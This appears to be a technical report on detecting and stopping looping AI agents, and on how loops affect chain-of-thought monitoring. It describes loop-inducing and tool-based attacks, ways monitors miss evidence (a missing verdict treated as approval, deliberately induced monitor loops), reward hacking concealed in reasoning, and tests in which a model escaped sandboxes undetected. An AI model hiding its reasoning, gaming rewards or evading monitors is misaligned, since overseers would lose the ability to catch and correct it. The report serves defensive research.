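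Attackers can also work through an agent's tools. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) tests a defence against three kinds of attack: adding unwanted messages to the context, making tool results much longer, and returning false errors so that the agent tries again. In *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), an attack through tools greatly increased costs while the agents still completed most of their tasks. The monitors in that study rarely flagged the attack, even when they had access to the agent's actions. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that a run was normal, so operators also need to compare the run's cost with the cost of similar tasks.

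Other attacks use text or altered images to make a model repeat itself within a single output. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence against these attacks. It acts on the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer of a model receives, adds to and passes on. The defender compares these numbers between repetitions in known attacks, then, in one early layer, weakens the ones most associated with repetition.

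The team tested the defence on three models that accept both images and text. The table shows the share of outputs that looped, including under a simple rule that stops the model from writing any sequence of a set length twice.

| Model and type of attack | No defence | Residual-stream defence | Blocking repeated sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B, image | 92% | 16% | 4% |
| InstructBLIP-7B, text (GCG) | 96% | 56% | 4% |
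| InstructBLIP-7B, text (LoopLLM) | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, image | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text (GCG) | 100% | 60% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text (LoopLLM) | 32% | 28% | 0% |
| LLaVA-7B, image | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| LLaVA-7B, text (GCG) | 76% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the residual-stream defence cut the loop rate from 85.5% to 28.5%. It worked much better against images than against text, and in three of the five text tests more than half the outputs still looped. The rates for individual tests are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only 25 outputs per test, so small differences mean little.

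Blocking repeated sequences stopped more loops, but it also prevents useful repetition. With the residual-stream defence, accuracy on a general knowledge test changed by only −2 to +1 percentage points across five text models. But the questions have short answers, so they do not test whether a model can still repeat text when a task requires it.

There is some evidence that the defence acts on a cause of the loops. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the selected numbers in an attacked model with those from a normal run, 80% of the looping outputs stopped looping. Replacing as many randomly chosen numbers stopped 40%. The reverse change did not make normal outputs loop, so the selected numbers contribute to the loops but are not enough to start one.

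The defence requires access to the model's internals and examples of attacks. It acts on repetition within an output, but an attacker who uses false tool errors can make an agent write a short, normal-looking call many times. The tests do not show that the defence would prevent this.

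## Stopping an agent that repeats itself

A detector that reads text can miss an agent that makes the same short, normal-looking call many times. The harness therefore needs its own safeguards, and developers should build them in this order:

1. Hard limits on steps, time and spending.
2. A detector for identical calls.
3. A detector for cycles and lack of progress.
4. A recovery step.
5. A handover to a person.

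Hard limits come first because they still work when every detector misses the loop.

### Hard limits

An agent needs all three limits, because a run can stay within one and far exceed another. In the Google developer forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a user described an app that kept repeating a successful tool call, in some cases for 37 hours. On one day, the app made only 83 calls to the model but cost more than £400. A spending limit would have prevented that bill even though the app stayed under a limit of 100 calls.

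The harness should check the spending limit before each call. Suppose the limit is $5 and a run has already cost $4.80. If the next call could use 100,000 input tokens at $3 per million and 10,000 output tokens at $15 per million, it could cost $0.45. The harness should refuse the call because it could bring the total to $5.25, and a check made afterwards would be too late to prevent that.

Limits should also cover the whole task. If an agent can take 50 turns per run and the surrounding code can restart it 10 times, the 11 runs can use 550 turns, so they need to share one budget. The time limit should end any processes the agent started, since background scripts can keep running after the agent stops.

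A sensible starting point for each limit is about twice what nearly all successful runs need. Raising it further may bring little benefit. In the joint testing exercise by Seah and colleagues, agents solved almost no additional tasks when the token limit was doubled.

### Finding missing limits in code

*When Agents Do Not Stop*, from July 2026, presents a program that looks for missing limits before the agent runs. The paper defines an infinite agentic loop as a failure in which a feedback path keeps triggering model calls, tool calls, other agents or workflow steps without an effective limit. A feedback path is a route through the code that leads from the output of one step back to an earlier step.

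The program, IAL-Scan, reads the code without running it:

1. It translates code written with any of eight agent frameworks into a common list of loops, model and tool calls, exits, limits and changes to stored data.
2. It connects these items in a graph, including links that the frameworks create indirectly, and finds every path that leads back to itself.
3. It keeps the paths that an agent can reach and that make costly calls or keep adding to stored data.
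4. It checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

A loop has no limit if its only exit depends on the model's output. The open-source project Bisheng, for example, keeps calling the model as long as its output includes a tool call, and each web search makes the conversation longer. The code contains a "break" statement, but it exits only an inner loop, and the outer loop ends only if the model produces a response without a tool call.

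IAL-Scan flagged 340 possible faults in a scan of 6,549 projects. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and human reviewers confirmed 68, in 47 projects. The most common faults were unlimited retries (17), unlimited repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14).

The 47 projects are only 0.7% of the total, but this probably understates the problem. The researchers found seven more faults when they checked alerts from two other methods, and IAL-Scan isn't designed to find an agent that makes no progress but stays within its limits. However, the reviewers judged from the code that these loops could run without a limit, which doesn't show that any of them did.

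In all six false alarms, the code did have a limit, but it was hard to trace, such as a counter outside the loop. A developer can also ask a general coding agent to look for missing limits, though this is less reliable. OpenAI's Codex, given three minutes per project, found 50 of the 68 confirmed faults but raised 140 alerts.

### A detector for identical calls

A simple detector uses a hash, a short code computed from a text. Identical texts always give the same hash. After each step, the harness joins the tool's name, arguments and result into one text and computes its hash. It keeps the hashes from the last few steps, called the window, and raises an alarm if one of them occurs too often.

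The table applies this rule to an invented log, with a window of six steps and an alarm at three matches. The last three columns count the matches under different definitions of "the same". The "cleaned" version ignores capitalization in the arguments.

| Step | Call | Result | Call only | Call and result | Cleaned call and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read_file("config.yml") | Not found | 1 | 1 | 1 |
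| 2 | read_file("config.yml") | Not found | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | read_file("config.yml") | Not found | 3, alarm | 3, alarm | 3, alarm |
| 4 | job_status(7) | 20% done | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | job_status(7) | 55% done | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | job_status(7) | 90% done | 3, alarm | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | search("refund policy") | No results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | search("Refund policy") | No results | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | search("Refund Policy") | No results | 1 | 1 | 3, alarm |

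All three versions catch the true loop in steps 1 to 3. Comparing only the calls causes a false alarm at step 6, where the agent is checking a job that is making progress. Comparing the results too avoids the false alarm, but the rule then misses the search loop unless the harness cleans the arguments first.

Cleaning has to suit the tool, because capital letters may not matter in a search but can matter in a file name. The source code of the coding agent VT Code, *vtcode-core 0.98.2*, treats different ways of writing the same folder as equal, and does the same with different names for the same argument. Results may need cleaning too, because an error message that includes the time looks new whenever it appears.

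For tools that change something, such as a payment tool that returns a new receipt number each time, the harness should compare only the calls and use a lower threshold.

The loop detection feature in OpenRouter's agent software, described in *Doom-Loop Detection*, lets developers set the comparison separately for each tool. They can choose which arguments to compare, or exempt a tool that is meant to check something repeatedly. Without an exemption, checking a job and getting "running" 20 times in a row would look like a loop, even when the comparison includes the result. An exempt tool still needs a maximum waiting time.

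### Cycles and lack of progress

Counting identical calls can miss an agent that alternates between two calls. *loop_detection.go*, a source file from the coding agent Crush, checks a window of 10 steps and flags a loop when the same hash of a call and its result occurs more than five times. If an agent alternates between two calls and their results stay the same, each hash occurs exactly five times in every window, so the check never flags the loop.

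A cycle detector compares each step with the one k steps earlier. If hᵢ is the hash of step i, a cycle of k steps has occurred r times in a row when

hᵢ = hᵢ₋ₖ for each of the last (r − 1) × k steps.

For the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, the cycle length k is 2 and the number of repetitions r is 3, so each of the last four steps must match the step two places before it. The harness can test every cycle length from 1 to 10 after each step with almost no computation.

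This test still requires exact matches. Detecting looser repetition requires a measure of progress, such as the number of tests that pass, files completed or new facts found. If the measure hasn't changed for, say, 15 steps, the harness can call a second model to judge whether the agent is stuck.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge in the tool AgentScope. The judge uses a language model to decide whether the second of two adjacent, equally long groups of steps repeats the first without observable progress. The model compares the purpose, actions, reasoning and results of corresponding steps, so it can recognise a loop even when the calls differ.

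This check is slow because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of suspicious groups. In a sample of 20 runs, it took about 85 seconds, longer than any other AgentScope check. It therefore makes more sense to run it after a faster detector has flagged a possible loop than after every step.

AgentScope is also too inaccurate to stop runs on its own. On 303 runs with deliberately added failures, it found the exact step that caused the failure in 28% to 35% of cases and the right type of failure in 42% to 46%, depending on the model and whether it had the correct solution. These figures cover ten types of failure, and Bi and colleagues do not give separate accuracy for loops. GPT-5.1, asked in a single prompt to diagnose the whole run, found the exact step in at most 4% of cases.

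### How existing agents detect loops

The open-source coding agent OpenHands has one of the broader sets of rules, which is described in *Agent Stuck Detector* and is on by default. Besides repeated calls and alternation, the detector checks for three or more agent messages in a row without progress, and for repeated errors about a full context. It compares the agent's stated thought along with each call, so an agent that rewords its reasoning before each identical call might escape the repeated-call rule.

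Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, checks for loops in two ways. Five identical calls in a row trigger the first check, according to a comment in *loop guard.rs*, a file from another agent project. In the second, a language model looks for less obvious loops later in the run. This check used to mistake legitimate batch work, such as adding a header to many files, for a loop. SandyTao520 (2026), in *fix(core): reduce LLM-based loop detection false positives*, traced the mistakes partly to the checking model not having received the user's request.

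The fix gave the checking model the user's request and told it to compare the arguments of each call. It also moved the first check from turn 30 to turn 40 and increased the default gap between checks from 3 turns to 10. These changes should reduce false alarms, but a loop that starts at turn 5 and that the simpler rule misses can now run for 35 turns before the first check. An automated reviewer also warned that the user's text could contain instructions that mislead the checking model.

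The table compares how three agents respond to two simple loops, assuming that each loop begins after at least 10 normal steps and that the results never change.

| Agent | The same call fails repeatedly | Two calls alternate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Alarm at the 3rd failure | Alarm after 6 cycles |
| Gemini CLI | Alarm at the 5th call | No alarm until the model-based check, from turn 40 |
| Crush | Alarm at the 6th call | No alarm |

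Another agent, OpenClaw, has documented two designs. One version of its *Tool-loop detection* page describes main detectors that are off by default. Once a user turns them on, they warn after 10 repeats and block after 20 if the results are also identical. Another version of the page describes a detector that is on by default, adds a warning at the third identical call in a row and ends the turn at the 20th. This detector ignores results, so it would end the turn of an agent that checks a long job 20 times in a row, even if the job was progressing.

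The first version also includes the doubtful advice that the most capable models rarely need the main detectors. Chen and colleagues found action loops even in agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The detectors add very little overhead, so developers should leave them on and choose a mild first response.

### Falling entropy as an early warning

An agent's actions can become more predictable long before they repeat. In *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues studied command-line agents and measured the entropy of each action from token probabilities. In runs that later looped, entropy drifted below its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before the repetition began.

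The detector compares recent entropy values with values from runs that did not loop. It uses the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be lower than those in another. Suppose a harness compares three recent values with three normal ones, and every recent value is lower than every normal one. If the groups did not differ, this would happen by chance 1 time in 20.

A harness that repeats such a test after every turn needs a much stricter threshold to avoid many false alarms during a long run. Routine work, such as making the same edit in 40 files, may also lower entropy without any loop. The signal is therefore better for triggering a closer check than for stopping a run.

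Duan, Shieh and colleagues also compared two remedies. Adaptive temperature makes the agent's choice of next action more random when the risk of a loop rises, and summarising replaces its long history with a shorter account. The table shows the loop rates.

| Model | No remedy | Adaptive temperature | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

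Adaptive temperature removed more loops, but the researchers prefer summarising for strong models because it preserves their accuracy better. This fits Gumaan's finding that replacing a failed call with a short description makes a repeat much less likely. Most loops continued under both remedies, though, so neither can replace a hard stop.

### Recovery and its risks

The mildest response to an alarm is to send the model a message. *feat(loop-reduction): implement iterative loop detection and model feedback*, by aishaneeshah, describes how Gemini CLI does this. The first alarm stops the current reply, and the program asks the model to check its progress and rethink its approach. A second alarm ends the run, even if it is for a different kind of loop. If only one turn remains at the first alarm, Gemini CLI ends the run without trying to recover.

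OpenRouter offers more levels of response. Its recommended settings record the loop at two repeats, block the call at three and end the run at six. Developers can also add a warning or hand the next turn to a stronger model, with a cap on how often this happens. OpenRouter warns against blocking calls without a limit that ends the run, because a model can keep requesting the blocked call.

Each response has its own risks.

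| Response | Main risk | How to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Send a warning | The model abandons useful work or ignores the warning | Say what has not changed, without quoting the failed call |
| Raise the temperature | The agent chooses a worse action | Limit it to a few turns and to tools that only read |
| Summarise the context | The agent forgets a result or repeats a payment | Keep a separate record of completed actions |
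| Go back to an earlier point | The agent repeats an action that already took effect | Check the outside system before continuing |
| Block the call | The agent can't finish legitimate checking, or finds a harmful way around the block | Exempt checking tools and restrict the alternatives |
| End the run | A false alarm leaves the work half finished | Save the state so that someone can resume |

Summarising and going back are especially risky because they change only the agent's record of what happened. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then gets stuck on the next step. If the harness returns it to a point before the payment, the money is still gone, but the agent has no record of sending it.

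An idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to one intended payment, reduces the risk of paying twice. If the payment service receives the same label again, it returns the first result instead of paying again. The harness must keep the label across retries, since a new label for each attempt would give no protection. If a service does not support such labels, the harness should check whether the payment went through before it allows another attempt.

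An agent can keep looping even after its context is shortened. OpenClaw therefore checks the first few tool calls after it shortens a conversation that had become too long. By default, it ends the run if the agent makes three calls with the same tool, arguments and result.

Loop detection can also stop an agent that isn't looping. In the Cursor forum thread *Connectivity issues abruptly break running streams of changes only when connected to Gemini models*, a user reported that Cursor kept stopping with a message about looping. A reply acknowledged that detection can trigger by mistake during long tasks with many changes.

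### Handing over to a person

If recovery fails, the harness should stop the agent and give a person enough information to decide what to do. A useful handover includes:

- The original request and the last step that made progress.
- The repeated calls and their results, with the number of repeats.
- Every action that changed something outside the agent, marked as completed, failed or unknown.
- The time and money spent, and what remains of each limit.

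The harness should compile this list from its own log, because a stuck agent may misreport its progress. "Unknown" matters most for calls that timed out, because the person needs to check those calls before anyone retries them.

The saved run must also be usable. When OpenRouter stops a run, it records an error for each unfinished call so that the conversation can continue later. It also keeps its counts of repeated calls after the user sends a new message. OpenHands examines only the history since the last user message, so if a user replies "continue" to a looping agent, the count of repeats starts again from zero. The overall spending limit should therefore carry over when a run resumes.

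### An acceptance test

Before deployment, the developer should cause failures on purpose and check where the agent stops. The first round of tests should replace the model with a script that keeps making the same calls whatever happens, because a real model might recover by luck and leave the hard stop untested. Gemini CLI's tests work this way, using prepared model replies and alarms. The second round should use the real model to measure how often it recovers after a warning.

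The table gives an example for a harness that warns after three identical steps or three rounds of a cycle, and hands the task to a person if the loop continues for two more calls. The harness limits the whole task to 100 calls and 30 minutes.

| Injected failure or normal task | Expected stopping point | Permitted side effects |
|---|---|---|
| A file tool always returns the same error | Warning after call 3, handover after call 5 | None |
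| The error contains a new time on each call | The same | None |
| Two searches alternate without results | Warning after call 6, handover after call 8 | None |
| A tool never replies | Stop at 30 minutes or the tool's own time limit | No process still running |
| The main agent keeps restarting a failing helper agent with new instructions | Stop at 100 calls in total | None |
| A payment goes through but the reply is lost | Handover if the payment's status remains unknown | One payment |
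| The harness summarises the context just after a payment | No stop | One payment |
| A job reports new progress on each of 30 checks, then finishes | No stop | One job |
| The user asks for a header in each of 40 files | No stop | One header per file |

The test should also include cases just below each threshold. Crush's developers included such a case in *fix: detect and stop tool call infinite loops*, which tests that exactly five repeats do not trigger loop detection.

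Developers can make the later tests more realistic by starting from real runs. Bi and colleagues added failures such as loops and early endings at suitable points in successful runs, then checked every altered run by hand. A failure that appears after 40 normal steps tests the agent with a long context, which a short artificial task does not.

How well the test detects false stops depends on the number of normal tasks. A harness that wrongly stops 5% of normal runs would still complete 60 independent runs without a false stop about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A clean result on 60 runs is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5%, while a clean result on 10 runs is only weak evidence. To check for side effects, the tester should inspect the test payment account, files and running processes directly, because the agent's final message may report one payment when there were two.

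## Monitoring reasoning text that loops

An agent's chain of thought can show why it took the actions recorded in its log. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Loops make the chain of thought less useful as evidence, and some remedies for loops may too.

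### What a monitor needs from the text

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. The right-hand column of the table contains inferences about how they apply to loops, not measured results.

| Condition | What a loop can do |
|---|---|
| The model writes its reasoning down, and needs to on hard tasks | The text repeats, so the reason for the next action may never appear |
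| People can read the text | Each sentence is readable, but the argument is hard to follow |
| The text reflects the model's actual computation | The repeated words may be unrelated to what the model computes next |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The important line is hard to find or lies beyond the monitor's length limit |
| The text adds something to the actions alone | Further copies add nothing |

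Two of these conditions can be tested fairly easily. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., 2025) uses a language model to grade each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether the user could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer.

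The team tested the grader by damaging good chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to half or less, while removing paragraphs lowered the coverage score. They then used the grader on five models from 2025 working on difficult benchmarks, including AIME. Average scores were 97% to nearly 100% for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. The reasons for lost legibility points included reasoning that was "repetitive and circular".

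These high scores are weak evidence about severe loops, because the team graded only correct answers. They had a sensible reason, which was to separate unclear reasoning from a lack of ability, but an output that loops until the token limit has no answer and is left out of the average. If a model solves 60 of 100 problems, gets 10 wrong and loops on 30, its legibility score describes only the 60. A developer who wants the score to reflect loops has to grade the unfinished outputs too and report them separately.

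### How a loop hides evidence

*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, so length alone is not the problem. A loop makes the text longer without adding the extra reasoning that a longer argument usually contains.

Suppose a monitor saves money by reading only 20 randomly chosen paragraphs of an agent's chain of thought, and one paragraph in the chain reveals that the agent plans to skip a required check. If the chain has 100 paragraphs, the monitor has a 20% chance of reading that one. If a loop adds 500 more paragraphs, the chance falls to 3.3%.

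A monitor that reads everything avoids this problem but has to process every copy. A loop can also push evidence past the monitor's length limit. Consider a chain of thought with 5,000 tokens of reasoning, 600 copies of a 40-token sentence, and 1,000 tokens of new reasoning that lead to an action. The table shows what a monitor with a limit of 8,000 tokens would read.

| Text given to the monitor | Reasoning before the loop | Reasoning after the loop |
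|---|---|---|
| The first 8,000 tokens | All | None |
| The last 8,000 tokens | None | All |
| The first 4,000 and the last 4,000 | The first 4,000 tokens | All |
| Everything, with exact copies replaced by one copy and a count | All | All |

Replacing the copies shortens the text to about 6,100 tokens and signals to the monitor that a loop occurred. The program should collapse only exact copies, so if the 412th copy ends with "and then delete the log", that copy has to stay. Semantic loops are riskier to shorten because a program would have to judge whether two differently worded paragraphs mean the same thing. For these, it is safer to give the monitor the whole text in several parts.

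Monitors also differ in how well they follow confusing text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that operators on a limited budget may rely on weak models to monitor strong ones, so the strong model's reasoning has to be clear enough for the weaker model to follow. A developer should therefore test looping transcripts on the monitor that will read them, because a stronger monitor may find a line that the weaker one misses.

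The hardest case for a monitor is a loop that ends in an unexplained action. Suppose an agent runs out of disk space, writes "I need to free up some space" 40 times, and then deletes a backup. The monitor can see the agent's goal in the text, but not why it chose the backup or whether it considered the consequences. The first new action after a loop deserves closer review than an ordinary step. Loops often begin when the model can't find a way forward, so the action that ends one may be a risky workaround.

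One response is to ask the agent for its reason before allowing the action. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that asking models follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning they wrote in reply made misbehaviour easier to detect. The model may still have made up its explanation afterwards. The reply is most useful when a monitor can check it, for example by looking up whether another copy of the backup exists.

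### When the monitor itself loops

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. A monitor that reasons before giving a verdict can loop like any other reasoning model. Reading a looping transcript may make this more likely, because models tend to continue repetition in their context. The effect may be weaker in a monitor, since it judges the transcript instead of continuing it.

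The system around the monitor must define what happens when the monitor returns no verdict. Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions, 200 of which follow looping reasoning. It fails to finish on 1% of the ordinary cases (98 actions) and 20% of the looping ones (40 actions). If the system treats a missing verdict as approval, 138 actions go ahead without a completed review, and 29% of them are from the 200 that most needed one. Under that rule, an agent could also get a harmful action approved by writing text that makes the monitor loop.

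The right response depends on what the action could do.

| Action awaiting review | If the monitor gives no verdict |
|---|---|
| Reading a file the agent may already access | Allow it, mark it as unreviewed and check it later |
| A change that is easy to undo | Hold it and try again with exact copies collapsed, using a different monitor |
| A payment, a deletion, or a change to permissions or logging | Block it until another monitor or a person approves it |

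The monitor needs its own token budget and a retry limit. If it must answer in a short format, such as a verdict followed by one sentence of explanation, a program can easily detect a missing verdict.

A second monitor helps more if it works differently from the first. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layers of monitoring that include a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and activation probes, which read a model's internal numbers. A probe writes no reasoning, so it can't loop, but it could still give poor results on repetitive text if its developers never tested it on any.

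### Does repeated text do hidden work?

A monitor loses little by skipping repeated text if the copies are idle, but they could in principle help the model compute. A model performs a full round of computation for every token it writes, whatever the token is, and later tokens can draw on the results. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which a chain of thought can help a model. The words can carry the steps of an argument, or the extra tokens can give the model room for computation that the words do not show. The paper cites an experiment by Pfau and colleagues in which models benefited from a chain of thought made only of meaningless filler tokens.

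In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) tested 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more legible.

*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* later repeated the R1 experiment on GPQA questions with the same code but a different company running the model, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No output scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. Both companies apparently stored the model's weights in the same compressed format, so the difference must come from something else in how they ran it. Much of the strange text may therefore have come from a fault in the original company's service rather than from a private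 notation.

OpenAI's o3 model produced phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A comment quoted in *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* attributes this to gradual drift in a writing style that nothing in training kept close to ordinary English. The comment argues that an efficient code would not need to repeat a word several times in a row. That is a reasonable argument against a compact code, but the extra tokens may still have given the model more room to compute.

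Two studies of loops suggest that the repeated text does no hidden reasoning. Duan and colleagues found that a model's internal state at a given word hardly changed from one cycle to the next. If the model were building up a hidden result across the repetitions, its state should change, although their measurements could have missed a small change. When Xie and colleagues deleted repetitive text and let the model resume, accuracy stayed close to its original level. However, they also added a sentence of encouragement and a new token budget, so the model could have redone any work that the deletion removed.

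A cleaner test would have these steps:

1. Collect outputs in which the model repeated itself, left the loop without help and gave an answer.
2. Cut each output where the repetition ends.
3. Prepare three versions of the text before the cut: unchanged, with every copy after the first removed, and with those copies replaced by the same number of filler tokens.
4. Have the model continue from each version many times at the same settings.
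5. Compare how often the continuations reach the correct answer.

| Accuracy with copies removed | Accuracy with filler | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The copies were idle |
| Lower | Unchanged | The model used the extra positions to compute |
| Lower | Lower | The repeated words helped, or the filler confused the model |
| Higher | Higher | The repetition was getting in the way |

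The test needs many continuations because, even with 400 independent ones per version and accuracy near 70%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 percentage points. The test also covers only loops that the model escaped. For endless loops, the tester can leave 2 copies of the repeated text in one version and 50 in another, ask the model to answer immediately, and check whether the extra copies improve the answers.

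On this evidence, small open models probably do no useful reasoning during verbatim loops. This is less certain for semantic loops, where the wording and the model's state keep changing, and for frontier models, which have become much better at reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier solved problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes.

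This affects how developers argue that a model is safe. Schulz proposes showing that a model can't carry out a dangerous task without its chain of thought, then monitoring the chain of thought for signs of that task. The first part fails if the test allows the model too little computation, so Schulz warns that such tests can underestimate a model if they ignore what it can do with meaningless tokens. For a model that loops, it makes sense to test repeated sentences too.

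### Can anti-loop training hide reasoning?

Penalising repetition in the reward changes the reasoning text that monitors read, and other kinds of training pressure on that text have made it less trustworthy. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published the best-known example in 2025. According to *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, they found that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can produce reasoning that still contains the bad behaviour, but in a form the monitor cannot detect.

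Google DeepMind has since reported figures from a small training run of its own, in which the reward process could see the model's reasoning (safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). The run concerned reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task as intended. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

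Reasoning can also become misleading when no reward applies to it. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the models' instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. In another, the model had to compare two equally good answers and got more reward for favouring the one from a Gemini model. A coding task rewarded programs that passed some tests but failed others. For comparison, they also trained the same models with rewards that matched the instructions.

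The models trained on the wrong rewards hacked them in 87% of outputs on average, versus 5% for the comparison models. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times too long.

Given Yan and Hewitt's result, a drop in monitorability after a developer adds a repetition penalty may come from a flaw in the main reward rather than from the penalty. To tell which, the developer needs a comparison model trained the same way without the penalty.

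A repetition penalty is probably much milder than training against a monitor, because it depends on whether a passage has appeared before, regardless of what the passage means. A model that writes "I will skip the check" once gets no penalty for it, so hiding the plan would not reduce its penalty. If training removes the repeats of a sentence, a monitor can still read the first copy.

Accidental pressure on the content of reasoning may have little effect if it is weak. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer was mostly persuaded, and wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise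 have caused.

The argument for a mild effect is weaker in three situations. One is when an agent has good reason to repeat itself. Suppose it writes the same 45-token explanation before each of 10 similar payments, and a developer applies Yeo and colleagues' penalty of 0.05 points for each token in a repeated 40-token sequence. The total penalty for the nine later explanations is 9 × 45 × 0.05 = 20.25 points, about ten times the largest reward for a correct answer in their setup. The agent would soon learn to make payments without explaining them. Counting repetition within each step instead of across the whole run avoids this.

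Reasoning can also become obscure when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output, according to work by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) that Yan and Hewitt cite. In most mathematics problems, a repetition penalty creates no such conflict, because looping doesn't help the model find the answer. But the cosine reward scores wrong answers higher when they are longer, and the model's easiest way to add length without triggering the penalty is to keep rewording the same idea. A monitor would then have to read a semantic loop instead of a verbatim one.

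The penalty can also make reasoning too brief. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists compression of the chain of thought, along with training against a monitor, among the kinds of training that had made its test models less monitorable. Compression doesn't target any particular content, so a content-neutral training goal can still reduce monitorability. A repetition penalty that also applies to short phrases, such as the three-token version that lowered accuracy in tests by Huang and colleagues, is closer to a general penalty on length.

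The table compares the risks of different remedies. The comparison is a judgement based on how each remedy works, because tests of these remedies measured loops and accuracy but not monitorability.

| Remedy | What it discourages | Likely effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding penalty | Repeated tokens in the current output, without training | Small, apart from errors in names or values that should repeat |
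| Training at the token where a loop starts, as in Antidoom | One choice in each example | Small |
| Reward penalty on long exact repeats | Copies of long passages | Small to moderate, through rewording and missing explanations |
| Reward penalty on words such as "Wait" | Visible signs of doubt | Moderate, because the monitor loses evidence that the model is unsure |
| Reward from a model that judges whether the reasoning is stuck | Whatever the judge dislikes | Potentially large, because the model can learn to write for the judge |

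Applying a penalty only to the final answer reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways a reward based only on the output can still change the reasoning. A model that learns to write acceptable answers may also start to write acceptable-looking reasoning. Because the answer depends on the reasoning, training also reinforces any reasoning that tends to lead to acceptable answers.

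Developers should still address loops, because a monitor learns almost nothing from 25,000 tokens of repeated text. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar view of rewards for individual reasoning steps, which may prove worth using for safety even if they make the reasoning harder to monitor. For loops, it makes sense to try decoding settings or training at a single token before adding a penalty to the reward.

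### Less visible reasoning in 2026

Anti-loop training is a greater concern because monitors have less and less other evidence to use. In *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight methods are likely to erode without effective intervention. By December, AISI had tested newer models, and in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

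One of these properties is a model's limited control over what it writes in its reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, found that this control was low across frontier models. In newer tests, AISI asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and recent models did so more often than earlier ones. 凤凰网 reports that they still struggled to keep the content out when their reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave the models explicit instructions, so the tests don't measure how often models leave content out unprompted.

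AISI also tested a monitor that sees only an agent's actions. It told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what an agent can reach. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the runs it attempted, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so these undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

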